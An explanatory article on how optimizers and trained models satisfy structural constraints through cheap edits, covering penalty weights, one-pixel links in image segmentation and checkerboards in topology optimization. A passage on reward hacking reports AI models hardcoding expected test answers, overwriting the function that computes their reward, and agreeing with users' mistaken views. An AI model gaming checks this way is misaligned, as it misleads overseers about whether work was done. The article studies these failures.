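# How optimizers satisfy structural constraints with cheap edits that defeat their purpose

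## Structural constraints, intent and the cost of an edit

A structural constraint is a loss, a reward or a pass/fail check on a property of a whole output, such as whether a road on a map forms one connected piece, a set of answers is consistent, a document follows a required format, or a program satisfies its specification. Designers add these constraints in optimization and machine learning because scores computed piece by piece tend not to capture such properties. For example, a map can have nearly every pixel right and still show a road cut in two.

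Structural constraints characteristically fail when the optimizer (the procedure that searches for a better score or trains a model towards one) finds a small local change that meets the constraint without serving its purpose. Image-segmentation networks, which sort an image's pixels into regions, have joined two regions with a line one pixel wide. Program-repair tools have made a failing test pass by deleting the function that failed.

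The intent of a constraint is what the designer wanted it to secure. The checker is the procedure that decides whether an output meets the constraint, such as a formula, a simulator, a test suite, a proof verifier or a short script. It measures the intent only in part. The base objective is everything else that counts towards the score, and the cheap edit is the change that satisfies the checker while worsening the base objective least. A shortcut is a solution that passes the checker through cheap edits but fails the intent, whether a model learned it or a search procedure found it. A degenerate solution is an extreme shortcut whose output has almost no content, such as an empty list or the same answer to every question.

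### The general form

Most of the known cases involve gradient descent or reinforcement learning. Gradient descent adjusts a model's numerical parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. One sampled output, or one run of behaviour, is called a rollout. For language models, the reward often comes from a program that runs unit tests or compares a final answer with the known one. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The remaining cases involve plain search through candidate designs or programs.

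In all of them the score has roughly the same shape. Written as a cost, the task is to

minimize B(y) + λ · V(y),

where y is the output, B(y) is its cost under the base objective, and V(y) is the degree to which the checker finds it in violation, zero for an output that passes. The penalty weight λ sets how much a unit of violation costs relative to everything else. A reward is the same thing with the sign reversed.

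Suppose that V is 1 for a failing output and 0 for a passing one. The lowest total cost is then B_fail + λ among failing outputs and B_pass among passing ones, where B_fail and B_pass are the lowest base costs in each group. The optimum is the output with the smaller total. Since λ is added only to failing outputs, it can change whether the optimum passes, but the best passing output is always the one with the lowest base cost. The intent affects the result only to the extent that B or V measures it.

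### A road with a gap

In an invented example, a map shows a road 6 pixels wide, with a gap 5 pixels long where a tree hides the tarmac. Changing a pixel in the gap from background to road adds a penalty of 1, because the picture shows no sign of road there. Leaving the road broken adds a penalty of λ = 10. A line one pixel wide across the gap changes 5 pixels, for a penalty of 5, while the full repair changes 5 × 6 = 30 pixels, for a penalty of 30. The line therefore has the lowest penalty of the three options, and the full repair has the highest.

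A designer who sees the thin line may conclude that the connectivity term is too weak. Changing it has this effect:

| Output | Cost at λ = 3 | Cost at λ = 10 | Cost at λ = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap left open | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| One-pixel line | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Full repair | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The optimizer leaves the gap open when λ is below 5 and adds the line when λ is above 5. The line is better than the full repair by 25 at every value of λ. Making connectivity a hard rule, which amounts to an infinite λ, also produces the line.

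This is consistent with the theory of penalty weights. *Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers* (Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues, 2026) treats problems with yes/no variables and linear constraints. For these problems, a weight is certainly high enough if it equals the cost of any known passing solution, minus a lower bound on the cost of any solution, plus any positive amount. At that weight the penalized problem has the same optimum as the constrained one. For the road, the line costs 5 and the bound is 0, so any weight above 5 will do. A much higher weight can do harm when the solver is approximate, as practical solvers usually are. Alessandroni and colleagues raised the weight on travelling-salesman and number-partitioning problems on Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a special-purpose optimization machine. Once most of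 the returned solutions met the constraints, further increases made their average objective significantly worse. An approximate solver with a huge λ might therefore return a bridge wider than one pixel, but only because it no longer distinguishes well between passing outputs. It might also return a crooked detour across the gap, which passes the same check.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to fixed penalties in deep learning for a different reason. A coefficient sets a trade-off between the task and the requirement, so engineers who need the requirement to hold at a particular level have to find the coefficient by trial and error. This took seven training runs in an example where half of a network's parameters had to be zero. For some problems no coefficient works, and each choice either violates the constraint or over-satisfies it and worsens performance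 on the task. They are criticizing objectives that add in the constrained quantity itself, which rewards improvement past the required level. They exempt classical penalties, which penalize only violations, as V does here. Their remedy is to solve the constrained problem directly, which secures the requirement as stated and so would produce the one-pixel line more reliably in the road example.

Penalizing missing width produces a full repair only if the penalty per missing pixel exceeds the edit penalty for adding one. Suppose each pixel of missing width adds μ to the score, where lower is better. A bridge k pixels wide then scores 5k + μ(6 − k). Each extra pixel of width adds 5 and removes μ, so the best connected road is one pixel wide when μ is below 5 and full width when μ is above 5. At μ = 6, the one-pixel line scores 5 + 30 = 35 and the full repair scores 30. The open gap, with all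 six pixels of width missing, scores 36 before the connectivity penalty is added, so the connectivity term is redundant at this setting. At μ = 4, the line scores 25 and still beats the full repair.

### Properties missing from the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved something close to a general version of the road result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine optimizes an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher, so the state would not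 be final. Road width behaves like an omitted attribute, and the minimum width of a connected road is one pixel. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the final state is not necessarily bad, since that depends on how low the minimum is and how much the person cares about the omitted attributes.

In a related argument from economics, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this to AI systems. The agent in their model divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns on each, and responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what the designer really values. Dimensions outside the evaluation never get more effort than the designer would choose, and generally get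 less. A dimension inside it can also get too little if its weight in the evaluation is below its true value, as with the road at μ = 4. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium rather than a mere bug. Their proof establishes the direction of the distortion more firmly than its size, which depends on how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. That has to be estimated by comparing the agent with and without evaluation.

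*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the framework of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to agents that care about all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which a catastrophic proxy objective can still exist.

### Where the price comes from

In the road example, the cost of each edit is explicit. In a trained model, much of that cost is implicit, because the training method favours some solutions over others that score equally well. For linear models with losses such as squared error, *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that when gradient descent reaches a minimum, it is the one closest to the starting point, whatever the step size.

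Reinforcement learning also tends to make small changes to a model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a plain right-or-wrong reward, and compared this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers. For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning changed the model less in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They attribute this to sampling, since training can only reinforce outputs that the model already produces with some frequency. Designers often add an explicit penalty for such changes. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback as the reward minus a weight times the KL divergence from a reference model.

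So how easily a language model reaches an edit depends partly on how close the edit is to what the model would have written anyway. Shenfeld and colleagues were studying how models forget old skills, so applying their result to shortcuts is an extrapolation. The same reasoning can also favor honest solutions. Where a model already solves a task honestly in a good share of its rollouts, the honest solution is probably closer than the shortcut. A mechanistic diagnosis explains why a model easily reaches a particular shortcut, based on the checker's definition, the training signal or the network's internals.

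### Neighbouring failures

A shortcut differs from an ordinary error. If a network labels a pond as road, the base objective already penalizes the mistake, and more data or longer training tends to reduce it. A shortcut scores better than the intended output, so a stronger optimizer is more likely to find it. A shortcut also differs from an unmet constraint, which occurs when λ is too small or the search stops early. The open gap at λ = 3 is an unmet constraint and is visible in the checker's result, but the checker reports success once the one-pixel line is in place.

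Reward hacking means obtaining high reward by exploiting a gap between the reward and the goal. Structural shortcuts that earn reward are one form of it. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines examples from eleven public datasets and sorts them into six categories. Some resemble the road example, such as a program that should group documents by topic but instead contains the expected group numbers for the known test inputs. Many do not, such as a model that agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, which isn't editing anything to satisfy a structural check. A model that overwrites the function computing its reward is also different, because it changes the checker rather than the output. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling such distinct mechanisms into one rate. Structural shortcuts can also occur without reward in the reinforcement-learning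 sense. When a network draws a thin bridge under a supervised loss, the same trade-off between the size of an edit and its benefit applies.

Wang and colleagues describe an evaluator as compressing many different behaviours into one score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score the same. A structural constraint likewise does not distinguish between the solutions that pass it, and the base objective then selects among them.

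### When the smallest change is the right one

Making the smallest edit that satisfies a constraint can be a legitimate goal. When a survey return contains contradictions, statistical agencies want to correct it while preserving as many of the person's answers as possible. Since the work of Ivan Fellegi and David Holt in 1976, the usual automatic method has been to change the smallest set of fields that makes the record consistent with the agency's rules.

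In *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing*, Massoli (2026) writes the task almost in the general form above, as a weighted count of rule violations plus λ times the cost of the changes. Because λ here multiplies the cost of the changes, setting it too large can let an inconsistent record with a low edit cost score better than every consistent one. Massoli proves that this cannot happen as long as λ times the cost of some known consistent correction stays below the smallest possible violation penalty. In a test on household survey data, a search guided by the same checks made 10,146 of 10,158 inconsistent records consistent. The other 12 lacked a value from an outside source, which the search was not allowed to invent.

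Consistent records can still be false, and Massoli leaves their accuracy to a separate assessment. In one of his small examples, a household reports that it received a housing allowance, leaves the amount blank and gives its housing costs as 1,000 euros. The rules require a positive allowance no larger than the costs. Filling in 500 repairs the record with a single change, which is provably the minimum. Filling in any other whole number from 1 to 1,000, or changing the first answer to No, would also repair it with one change.

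Human editors do not always make the smallest change. At Statistics Netherlands, staff and software edited the same business data, and *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* (2016) reports systematic differences between the results. For example, editors sometimes swapped the values of associated cost and revenue items, which changes two fields when changing one might have satisfied the rules. The paper proposes letting one edit operation change several fields at once. This changes which corrections count as small, much as the penalty for missing width did in the road example.

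The smallest repair to a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities, can be wrong. *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (Lin, Fierro and colleagues, 2027) describes a model of a building in which every heating and cooling zone must connect to exactly one air-handling unit. One zone has lost its connection. Adding a single link satisfies the rule, but the building's equipment schedule lists an airflow-control box between the zone and the unit, so the correct repair has to add the box, its connection points and the links that join them.

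To measure how much valid repairs can differ from correct ones, Lin and colleagues damaged two valid building graphs in known ways and had a language-model agent repair them. Of 2,400 runs, under five policies for consulting the building's documents, only 17 ended with a graph that still broke a rule. Without the documents, however, the repairs only moderately matched the edits that would have restored the original. Their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalize both missing and superfluous edits, were between 0.49 and 0.66 across six groups of tests. Access to the documents raised the score by a median of 0.36 in one group and lowered it by 0.13 in another. Easy edits may not explain all of this shortfall. In one run with the documents available, the agent failed to find a damper's existing connection point and created a new one, an ordinary error that still satisfied the rules.

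## Image segmentation: regions joined by a line one pixel wide

The invented road of the previous section has real counterparts in medical and aerial images. A segmentation network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to some structure, such as a blood vessel, a road or the membrane around a nerve cell. The pixels above a threshold, usually 0.5, form the mask. The standard training losses compare the prediction with a human annotation, either pixel by pixel (cross-entropy) or by the overlap of the two regions (Dice loss). Neither depends directly on whether a region is in one piece.

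In thin structures, a few wrong pixels can cut a vessel in two, or open a membrane so that two cells merge into one. In 2019, Hu, Li and colleagues explained in *Topology-Preserving Deep Image Segmentation* why ordinary training leaves such errors in place. The difficult spots are mostly blurred, they make up a tiny share of the training pixels, and annotating more images does not change that share. On DRIVE, a set of 20 retinal photographs, a network called DIVE labelled 95.5% of pixels correctly but had a Betti error of 3.28. Betti numbers count a shape's connected components and holes, and the error here is the average difference in the number of holes between prediction and annotation, measured on small patches.

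Hu and colleagues based their network on DIVE and added a topological term to the cross-entropy loss, with a weight λ, as in the general form B + λV. Their Betti error was lower than DIVE's on retinal vessels (1.08 against 3.28), aerial images of roads (1.28 against 3.60) and one set of nerve-cell membranes (0.43 against 3.19). Pixel accuracy differed by less than 0.3 percentage points. On another membrane dataset, training on annotations widened by one or two pixels instead gave Betti errors above 4, against 1.11 with the topological term.

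### Persistent homology on a small grid

A small change in a pixel's probability usually leaves the number of pieces in a mask unchanged, so the count gives gradient descent no useful gradient. Persistent homology avoids this problem by recording the thresholds at which components and holes appear and disappear. In the invented example below, a vessel three pixels wide runs from left to right, with a gap at column 3.

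| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Middle row | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Bottom row | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The procedure lowers a threshold from 1 to 0 and keeps every pixel at or above it. Pixels that share an edge count as neighbours.

1. At 0.95, the middle pixel of column 1 appears, and with it a component.
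2. At 0.90, a separate component appears in column 5.
3. Down to 0.80, every new pixel joins one of these two components. Nothing changes between 0.80 and 0.35, so at the usual threshold of 0.5 the vessel is in two pieces.
4. At 0.35, the middle pixel of the gap appears and touches both components. They merge, and by convention the younger one dies.

The older component never merges into another, so its death counts as 0. The two components' birth and death values, (0.95, 0) and (0.90, 0.35), form a persistence diagram.

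The annotation has one component, with the pair (1, 0). The loss matches it to the nearest predicted pair, (0.95, 0), and treats the other pair as noise. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MSSSeg*, a system for segmenting everyday scenes, use a simple form of the penalties: (1 − b)² + d² for a matched pair with birth b and death d, and (b − d)² for an unmatched one. For the grid this gives

(1 − 0.95)² + 0² + (0.90 − 0.35)² = 0.0025 + 0.3025 = 0.305.

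Only three of the 15 probabilities appear in this sum, and their pixels are called the critical pixels. The gradient is −0.10 at the 0.95 pixel, +1.10 at the 0.90 pixel, −1.10 at the 0.35 pixel and zero everywhere else. A step of gradient descent raises the middle pixel of the gap and leaves the other two unchanged. It also lowers the peak on the right, because erasing the right-hand piece would also leave a single component.

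The pixels above and below the middle pixel of the gap receive no gradient later either. The death value of the younger component is the lowest probability on the best path between the two peaks, where the best path is the one whose weakest pixel is strongest. If training lifts the middle pixel to 0.80, the loss falls to 0.0025 + (0.90 − 0.80)² = 0.0125, whether the pixels above and below stay at 0.20 and 0.10 or also rise to 0.80. The topological term therefore favors a connecting path but does not depend on its width.

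Similarly, a hole appears when a ring of pixels closes and disappears when its interior fills. If the lowest probability in the membrane around a cell is 0.40 and the lowest inside the cell is 0.05, the hole has the pair (0.40, 0.05). The loss raises the first value and lowers the second, and a membrane one pixel thick is enough to close the ring.

*MSSSeg* treats this sparsity as an advantage because the loss repairs a break without disturbing the rest of the prediction. The sparsity also creates a risk of overfitting to the critical pixels, so Hu and colleagues had to set λ to around 1/10,000. When they raised it, the Betti error first fell and then rose. They also proved that a topological loss of zero gives the mask the same Betti numbers as the annotation, but matching these counts does not guarantee anything about width.

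Supervised training need not produce a thin line. The annotation marks the full width of the vessel, so the cross-entropy term pushes up the values of all three pixels in the gap, whereas in the road example every extra pixel was penalized. The pixels also share the network's parameters, so raising one can raise others that look similar. But cross-entropy had already left the gap open, and the topological term acts at only one point in it. In a sample patch that Hu and colleagues tracked during training, the map settled early and then changed only where it mattered for the topology.

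### The one-pixel link and a width-aware remedy

Li, Tai and Liu (2026), in *Topology-Guaranteed Image Segmentation*, show the shortcut on a retinal image. A U-Net, a standard segmentation network, leaves a vessel in separate pieces. With a persistent-homology term added, the network joins the pieces with a line one pixel wide. They attribute this to the mathematical definition of connectedness. Persistent homology represents the image as a complex of points, edges and faces, and two parts of a complex are connected if they share a single point, which corresponds to one pixel.

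Li, Tai and Liu found the same behaviour in segmentation models that fit each image directly, without training on annotations for the topological term. The designer specifies how many components and holes the result should have, and the standard topological term usually produces them as lines or holes one pixel wide. The analogy with the road is closer here, because no annotation penalizes the model for missing width. The researchers warn that artificially thin vessels could mislead a physician or distort an analysis of blood flow, and that navigation software needs the true width of a road.

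Their remedy changes the value that the loss reads at a critical pixel. Where a component or hole dies, the loss uses a smooth minimum over a small neighbourhood instead of the pixel's own probability:

−ε ln Σ exp(−u/ε),

where the sum runs over the probabilities u in the neighbourhood and ε controls the smoothing. (Their continuous version has an integral in place of the sum.) This value is high only if the whole neighbourhood is high. Where a component or hole is born, the loss uses a smooth maximum. The push on a death point then spreads over the neighbourhood in proportion to exp(−u/ε), so the weakest pixels receive most of it. In the grid above, with the radius of one pixel and ε = 0.0625 that they used for neural networks, the bottom pixel of the gap would receive 82% of the push, the top pixel 16.5% and the middle pixel 1.5%.

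Li, Tai and Liu tested the term with four network designs on two datasets, one of nerve-cell membranes and one of bladder walls. The table lists the errors in the number of components for the membranes and in the number of holes for the bladder walls.

| Network and data | No topological term | Standard term | Width-aware term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PottsMGNet, membranes | 0.293 | 0.309 | 0.292 |
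| DeepLabV3+, membranes | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.291 |
| UNet++, membranes | 0.269 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| SegFormer, membranes | 0.283 | 0.287 | 0.281 |
| PottsMGNet, bladders | 0.450 | 0.433 | 0.333 |
| DeepLabV3+, bladders | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.408 |
| UNet++, bladders | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| SegFormer, bladders | 0.117 | 0.183 | 0.067 |

The width-aware term has the lowest error in seven of the eight rows. The standard term is worse than no topological term in three rows. On membranes the gains are small, and the test set had only six images. On bladders, SegFormer's error fell from 0.117 to 0.067, a total miscount of 8 holes instead of 14 over 120 images. Overlap scores mostly improved by less than one percentage point.

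These figures are only indirect evidence about width. Two of the other scores measure how well boundaries agree, and the width-aware term usually improves them relative to the standard one, but no score measures the thickness of a repaired link, so the evidence for that comes from the example images. The method also doesn't estimate how wide each vessel should be. The designer sets one radius for the whole image, and Li, Tai and Liu propose that a future network predict a radius that varies across the image.

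### The right number of holes in the wrong places

A persistence diagram leaves out width, and *Persistent Homology with Improved Locality Information for more Effective Delineation* (Oner, Garin and colleagues, 2021) showed that it also leaves out location. In a yes/no annotation, every component or hole appears at 1 and disappears at 0, so the diagram contains the same pair repeated and shows only how many there are.

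In one synthetic example, the true road map has four loops. The prediction omits part of one road, which merges two loops, and extends another road too far, which splits a loop in two, so it still has four loops despite both errors. The loss matches the false loop to a real one, and training with this loss can make the errors worse.

To account for location, Oner and colleagues have the network predict each pixel's distance from the nearest road, then add a slope across the image before applying the thresholds, so that loops in different places appear at different thresholds. The direction of the slope changes at random during training. In a test, they inserted 30 breaks and false links, one at a time, into correct distance maps. A new error lowered the older loss for distance maps about 40% of the time, compared with about 20% for the loss with the slope.

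They then trained networks on the Massachusetts roads dataset and measured the Betti error and path similarity. Path similarity is a score out of 100 that compares the lengths of the shortest routes in the predicted and true maps.

| Training loss | Betti error (lower is better) | Path similarity (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy alone | 3.12 | 60.9 |
| With standard persistent homology | 1.28 | 62.5 |
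| With distance maps | 1.09 | 65.0 |
| With distance maps and slope | 0.90 | 68.7 |
| Explicit penalty for each break | 1.29 | 73.4 |

Standard persistent homology cut the Betti error by more than half, but it raised path similarity by only 1.6 points, less than the variation between training runs. The loss in the last row, which penalizes every break directly, had almost the same Betti error but much higher path similarity. The number of loops is therefore a poor measure of whether a road map is usable. The contrast was milder on a second dataset of city roads, where standard persistent homology raised path similarity from 63.4 to 67.3.

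### Losses on neighbours, paths and whole components

Other remedies do not use persistence diagrams and act on more pixels at once. *Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation* (Valverde, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) replaces each pixel's score during training with that of the worst-classified pixel of the same class nearby. A pixel inside an annotated structure takes the lowest score among the structure's pixels in a small window around it, and a background pixel takes the highest score among the background pixels in its window. A weak pixel in a gap therefore counts several times, and the surrounding pixels cannot score well until the network improves it.

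In *CAPE* (Esmaeilzadeh, Garaaghaji and colleagues, 2025), a model predicts each pixel's distance from the nearest vessel. The method picks two connected points in the annotated vessel network and finds the route between them that stays closest to the predicted vessels. The loss is the sum of the squared predicted distances along that route. A mask keeps the route within a narrow band around the annotated one, because otherwise it could avoid a gap by going round a loop.

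*Efficient Connectivity-Preserving Instance Segmentation with Supervoxel-Based Loss Function* (Grim, Chandrashekar and Sümbül, 2025) uses a loss that adds an extra penalty over the whole of each critical component. A connected set of missed pixels is critical if removing it from the annotation would change the number of connected pieces. The loss treats false links the same way. For tree-shaped objects such as neurons, the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the image.

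Applied to the gap in the invented grid, the losses act on different pixels:

| Loss | Top pixel (0.20) | Middle pixel (0.35) | Bottom pixel (0.10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard persistent homology | No push | Full push | No push |
| Width-aware term of Li, Tai and Liu | 16.5% of the push | 1.5% | 82% |
| Worst neighbour in a 3 × 3 window (Valverde and colleagues) | Counted 3 times | Not counted | Counted 6 times |
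| Cheapest path (Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues) | No push | Full push | No push |
| Critical component (Grim and colleagues) | Counted | Counted | Counted |

The path loss spreads its gradient along the length of a connection but not across it, so a route one pixel wide still satisfies it. That matters less for tracing centrelines, the task used to evaluate it. The component loss initially covers the full width of the gap, but once the middle pixel is in place, the pixels above and below it no longer separate the two halves. The fast version would then stop treating those pixels as critical, leaving only the ordinary loss to widen the link.

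Valverde and colleagues compared losses on 13 datasets. On FIVES, a set of retinal images, the standard combination of cross-entropy and Dice loss miscounted the connected components by 10.82 per image on average. Hu and colleagues' loss reduced this to 8.09, and the worst-neighbour method with a three-pixel window reduced it to 6.94. Combining these two methods reduced it to 6.36. The overlap score was 0.92 in every case.

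The best window was about as wide as the vessels. For vessels with a median thickness of 9.7 pixels, a window of nine pixels gave the lowest error, 4.79, while a window of eleven gave 7.80. When the images were smaller and the vessels 7.2 pixels thick, the best window was seven. So this method, like the width-aware term, works best when the designer supplies a length that suits the structure. It worsened results on a dataset of multiple sclerosis lesions, which were far smaller on average than the livers and stroke lesions in three of the other datasets. On one road dataset, it improved the component count compared with most other losses but reduced the overlap.

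Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues report path similarity for the path loss instead of component counts. On DRIVE, it rose from 68.2 with a per-pixel loss to 80.2 with the path loss, while the best competing method reached 77.7. On a set of membrane images, it rose from 81.9 to 93.6. We cannot rank these results against the component counts on FIVES because the measures and data differ.

### How evaluation can misstate success

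The number of components in an image depends on which pixels count as neighbours. Two pixels that touch only at a corner are connected if each pixel has eight neighbours, but not if it has four. Berger, Lux and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of topology-aware image segmentation*, counted the vessel components in the DRIVE annotations both ways and got 132 with eight neighbours and 18,850 with four. The smallest vessels in these annotations are diagonal chains of single pixels, which the four-neighbour rule splits into separate components. A diagonal repair one pixel wide would therefore join two regions only under the eight-neighbour rule.

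Berger and colleagues trained and evaluated six losses on membrane images under both the four-neighbour and eight-neighbour rules for connecting pixels. The rankings under the two rules had an average correlation of −0.63. The plain Dice loss, for example, ranked last on errors in matched components under the four-neighbour rule and first under the eight-neighbour rule. Most of the earlier papers they examined did not specify which rule was used.

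Annotations also contain meaningless specks that count as holes. When Berger and colleagues removed background specks of up to five pixels from DRIVE and repeated the training and evaluation, the errors in the number of holes fell by 43% on average, while the overlap score barely changed. In the aerial road images, the strip between two lanes can break up into dozens of tiny regions because the resolution is too low.

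A stricter measure, the Betti matching error, counts a component or hole as correct only if it matches one in the same place in the annotation. On the cleaned DRIVE annotations, Hu and colleagues' loss reduced the error in the number of holes from 6.35, with plain Dice loss, to 4.50. But the matching error for holes rose from 11.88 to 13.72, the worst of the six losses. Training on the count improved the count but made the locations worse, as Oner and colleagues' argument would predict. For connected components the improvement was real, with the matching error falling from 9.59 to 3.12. Holes also matter less than components in retinal images, where many holes appear only because vessels cross in a flat photograph.

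Berger and colleagues therefore recommend choosing and stating a connectivity rule for each dataset, using matching errors, and reporting components and holes separately. In one of their examples, a prediction with detached vessels has a combined error of 2, while a more useful one that only lacks some meaningless specks has an error of 10. None of these recommendations addresses width. A one-pixel link in the right place adds nothing to the matching error, and the pixels missing from its width barely lower the overlap score. Detecting the shortcut requires measuring thickness separately at the repaired points.

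### Thin bridges added on purpose

Whether a thin link is a failure depends on what the mask is for. Software that labels the branches of a vessel tree or traces its centrelines needs the tree to be connected, and a narrow bridge may be enough to connect it. *Mind the Gap* (Drwiega, Szymanski and Wodzinski, 2026) deliberately adds such bridges to three-dimensional vessel masks from nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system.

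For each mask, the method fits a deformable surface mesh to the predicted vessels and proposes bridges between disconnected pieces, either along the mesh or directly between nearby ends. A direct bridge needs support from nearby parts of the mesh. The method accepts a bridge only if it joins the intended pieces and adds little new volume, with limits of 3% to 15% depending on the dataset. Each bridge's radius follows that of the vessel around it, within set bounds, so the bridges carry some of the width information that persistent homology discards.

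| Vessels | Overlap (Dice), before and after | Number of components | False-branch fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aorta | 0.934 → 0.934 | 3.35 → 1.01 | 0.056 → 0.055 |
| Arteries at the base of the brain | 0.870 → 0.867 | 2.58 → 1.02 | 0.040 → 0.063 |
| Pulmonary arteries | 0.877 → 0.876 | 87.46 → 1.56 | 0.130 → 0.132 |

The method also lowers the component count by deleting pieces. In the aorta, removing distant fragments before any repair reduced the average count from 3.35 to 2.47. But Drwiega and colleagues also report an overlap score that measures how well whole components match the true ones. It rose from 0.596 to 0.992 in the aorta and from 0.028 to 0.862 in the pulmonary arteries, so most of the new connections there appear to be sound. The evidence is weaker for the brain arteries, where the share of false branches grew by more than half.

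The repair step doesn't use the original scan or the network's probabilities, so it can only use the shape of the surrounding mask to distinguish a real interruption in a vessel from a segmentation error. It also estimates the width of an added bridge from the neighbouring vessel. That width matters in a simulation of blood flow, but none of the reported scores measures its accuracy.

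## Mechanical design: parts joined at a single point

The one-pixel links in segmented images have a counterpart in mechanical design, where the width of a joint can determine whether a part holds together. The checker is usually a simulation of the part under load. A standard simulation treats two pieces of material as joined if they share a single grid point, and the joint transmits force even though it has no width.

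Topology optimization is an automated search for the best layout of material in a given space. Its uses include airplane wings, cantilevers and beams, according to *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022). In the density-based version, the designer specifies the space, the supports, the loads and a limit on material, such as 30% of the volume. The program then works as follows:

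1. It divides the space into cells and gives each the same density, on a scale from 0 (empty) to 1 (solid).
2. A finite-element simulation calculates how the structure deforms. It computes displacements only at the nodes, which in the simplest elements are the four corners of each cell, and interpolates between them.
3. The program calculates how a small change in each density would affect the objective, and shifts material to where it helps most.
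4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the layout settles.

The usual objective is to minimize compliance, the work that the load does in deforming the structure. Stiff structures have low compliance.

A workshop cannot make a cell of density 0.5 out of one solid material. *eCNNTO* (2026) describes the widely adopted solution, solid isotropic material with penalization (SIMP). SIMP gives a cell of density ρ a stiffness of ρ^p times that of solid material, where p is often 3. With p = 3, a half-dense cell uses half the material but has one eighth of the stiffness, which is usually a waste. SIMP therefore acts as a soft structural constraint meant to produce a clear layout of solid and empty regions.

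### Checkerboards

The optimizer can satisfy this constraint by alternating solid and empty cells in a checkerboard. No cell has an intermediate density, so the penalty never applies, but the region still behaves like a half-dense material in the simulation. In a real part, the solid squares would touch only at their corners.

Rahmatalla and Swan (2004), in *A Q4/Q4 continuum structural topology optimization implementation*, credit the explanation to Alejandro Díaz and Ole Sigmund, who in 1995 calculated the stiffness of checkerboards using only the displacements that four-node elements can represent and found it artificially high. A simplified version of the calculation shows the size of the error. Suppose a large checkerboard stretches evenly in the simulation. Every node touches two solid cells, diagonally opposite each other. An evenly stretched cell pulls on its opposite corners with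 equal and opposite forces, so the two pulls on each node cancel and the evenly stretched pattern is in balance. The solid cells store as much energy as they would in a solid plate, and the empty cells store none. The simulated checkerboard is therefore exactly half as stiff as a solid plate and four times as stiff as a uniform region of density 0.5 at p = 3. A real checkerboard would have almost no stiffness, because the material would give way at the corners, but four-node elements cannot represent deformation that concentrated.

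*Checkerboard Problem to Topology Optimization of Continuum Structures* (2013) reports that the checkerboard pattern appears where shear stress is high in a cantilever beam. The calculation suggests why. Under a pull in one direction, parallel bars made of half the material are half as stiff as a solid plate, so a checkerboard has no advantage over them. Shear combines a pull in one direction with a push at right angles to it, and no real layout using half the material is half as stiff as a solid plate against both.

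This diagnosis led to some remedies. Elements with eight or nine nodes can represent more of the deformation near a corner, and they mostly prevent checkerboards, although Rahmatalla and Swan note that mild ones still appeared in some tests. *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (2017) addresses the diagnosed problem more directly, using an estimate of the simulation's error to steer the optimizer away from layouts that are simulated inaccurately. In its test, a heat conduction problem on 32,768 elements, plain SIMP produced checkerboards with a large estimated error, while the regularized version produced the branching designs typical of the problem. In heat conduction, a four-node simulation can greatly overestimate how well a checkerboard conducts. If empty cells conduct heat a millionth as well as solid ones, the simulation gives a checkerboard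 half the conductivity of solid material. The exact value is the geometric mean of the two conductivities, or one thousandth that of solid material.

The usual remedy, however, is a filter that would suppress one-cell patterns whatever their cause. *STORX* (2026), an open-source design program, attributes checkerboards to overestimated stiffness but removes them with such a filter, which averages over neighbouring cells and enforces a minimum feature size. Rahmatalla and Swan object that the designer has to choose the filter's strength for each problem, and that each strength can have a different optimal design.

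Rahmatalla and Swan instead placed the densities at the nodes and interpolated between them, so that density could not jump from solid to empty at the edge of a cell. This eliminated checkerboards but sometimes produced another artifact. On a beam six times as long as it was high, with a coarse mesh of 60 by 10 cells, the design had alternating layers and isolated islands of material. These faded as the mesh became finer, but each refinement added more thin members. Limiting the total perimeter of the material solved both problems, and the coarse mesh then gave virtually the same design as a much finer one. Rahmatalla and Swan did not settle what caused the layering.

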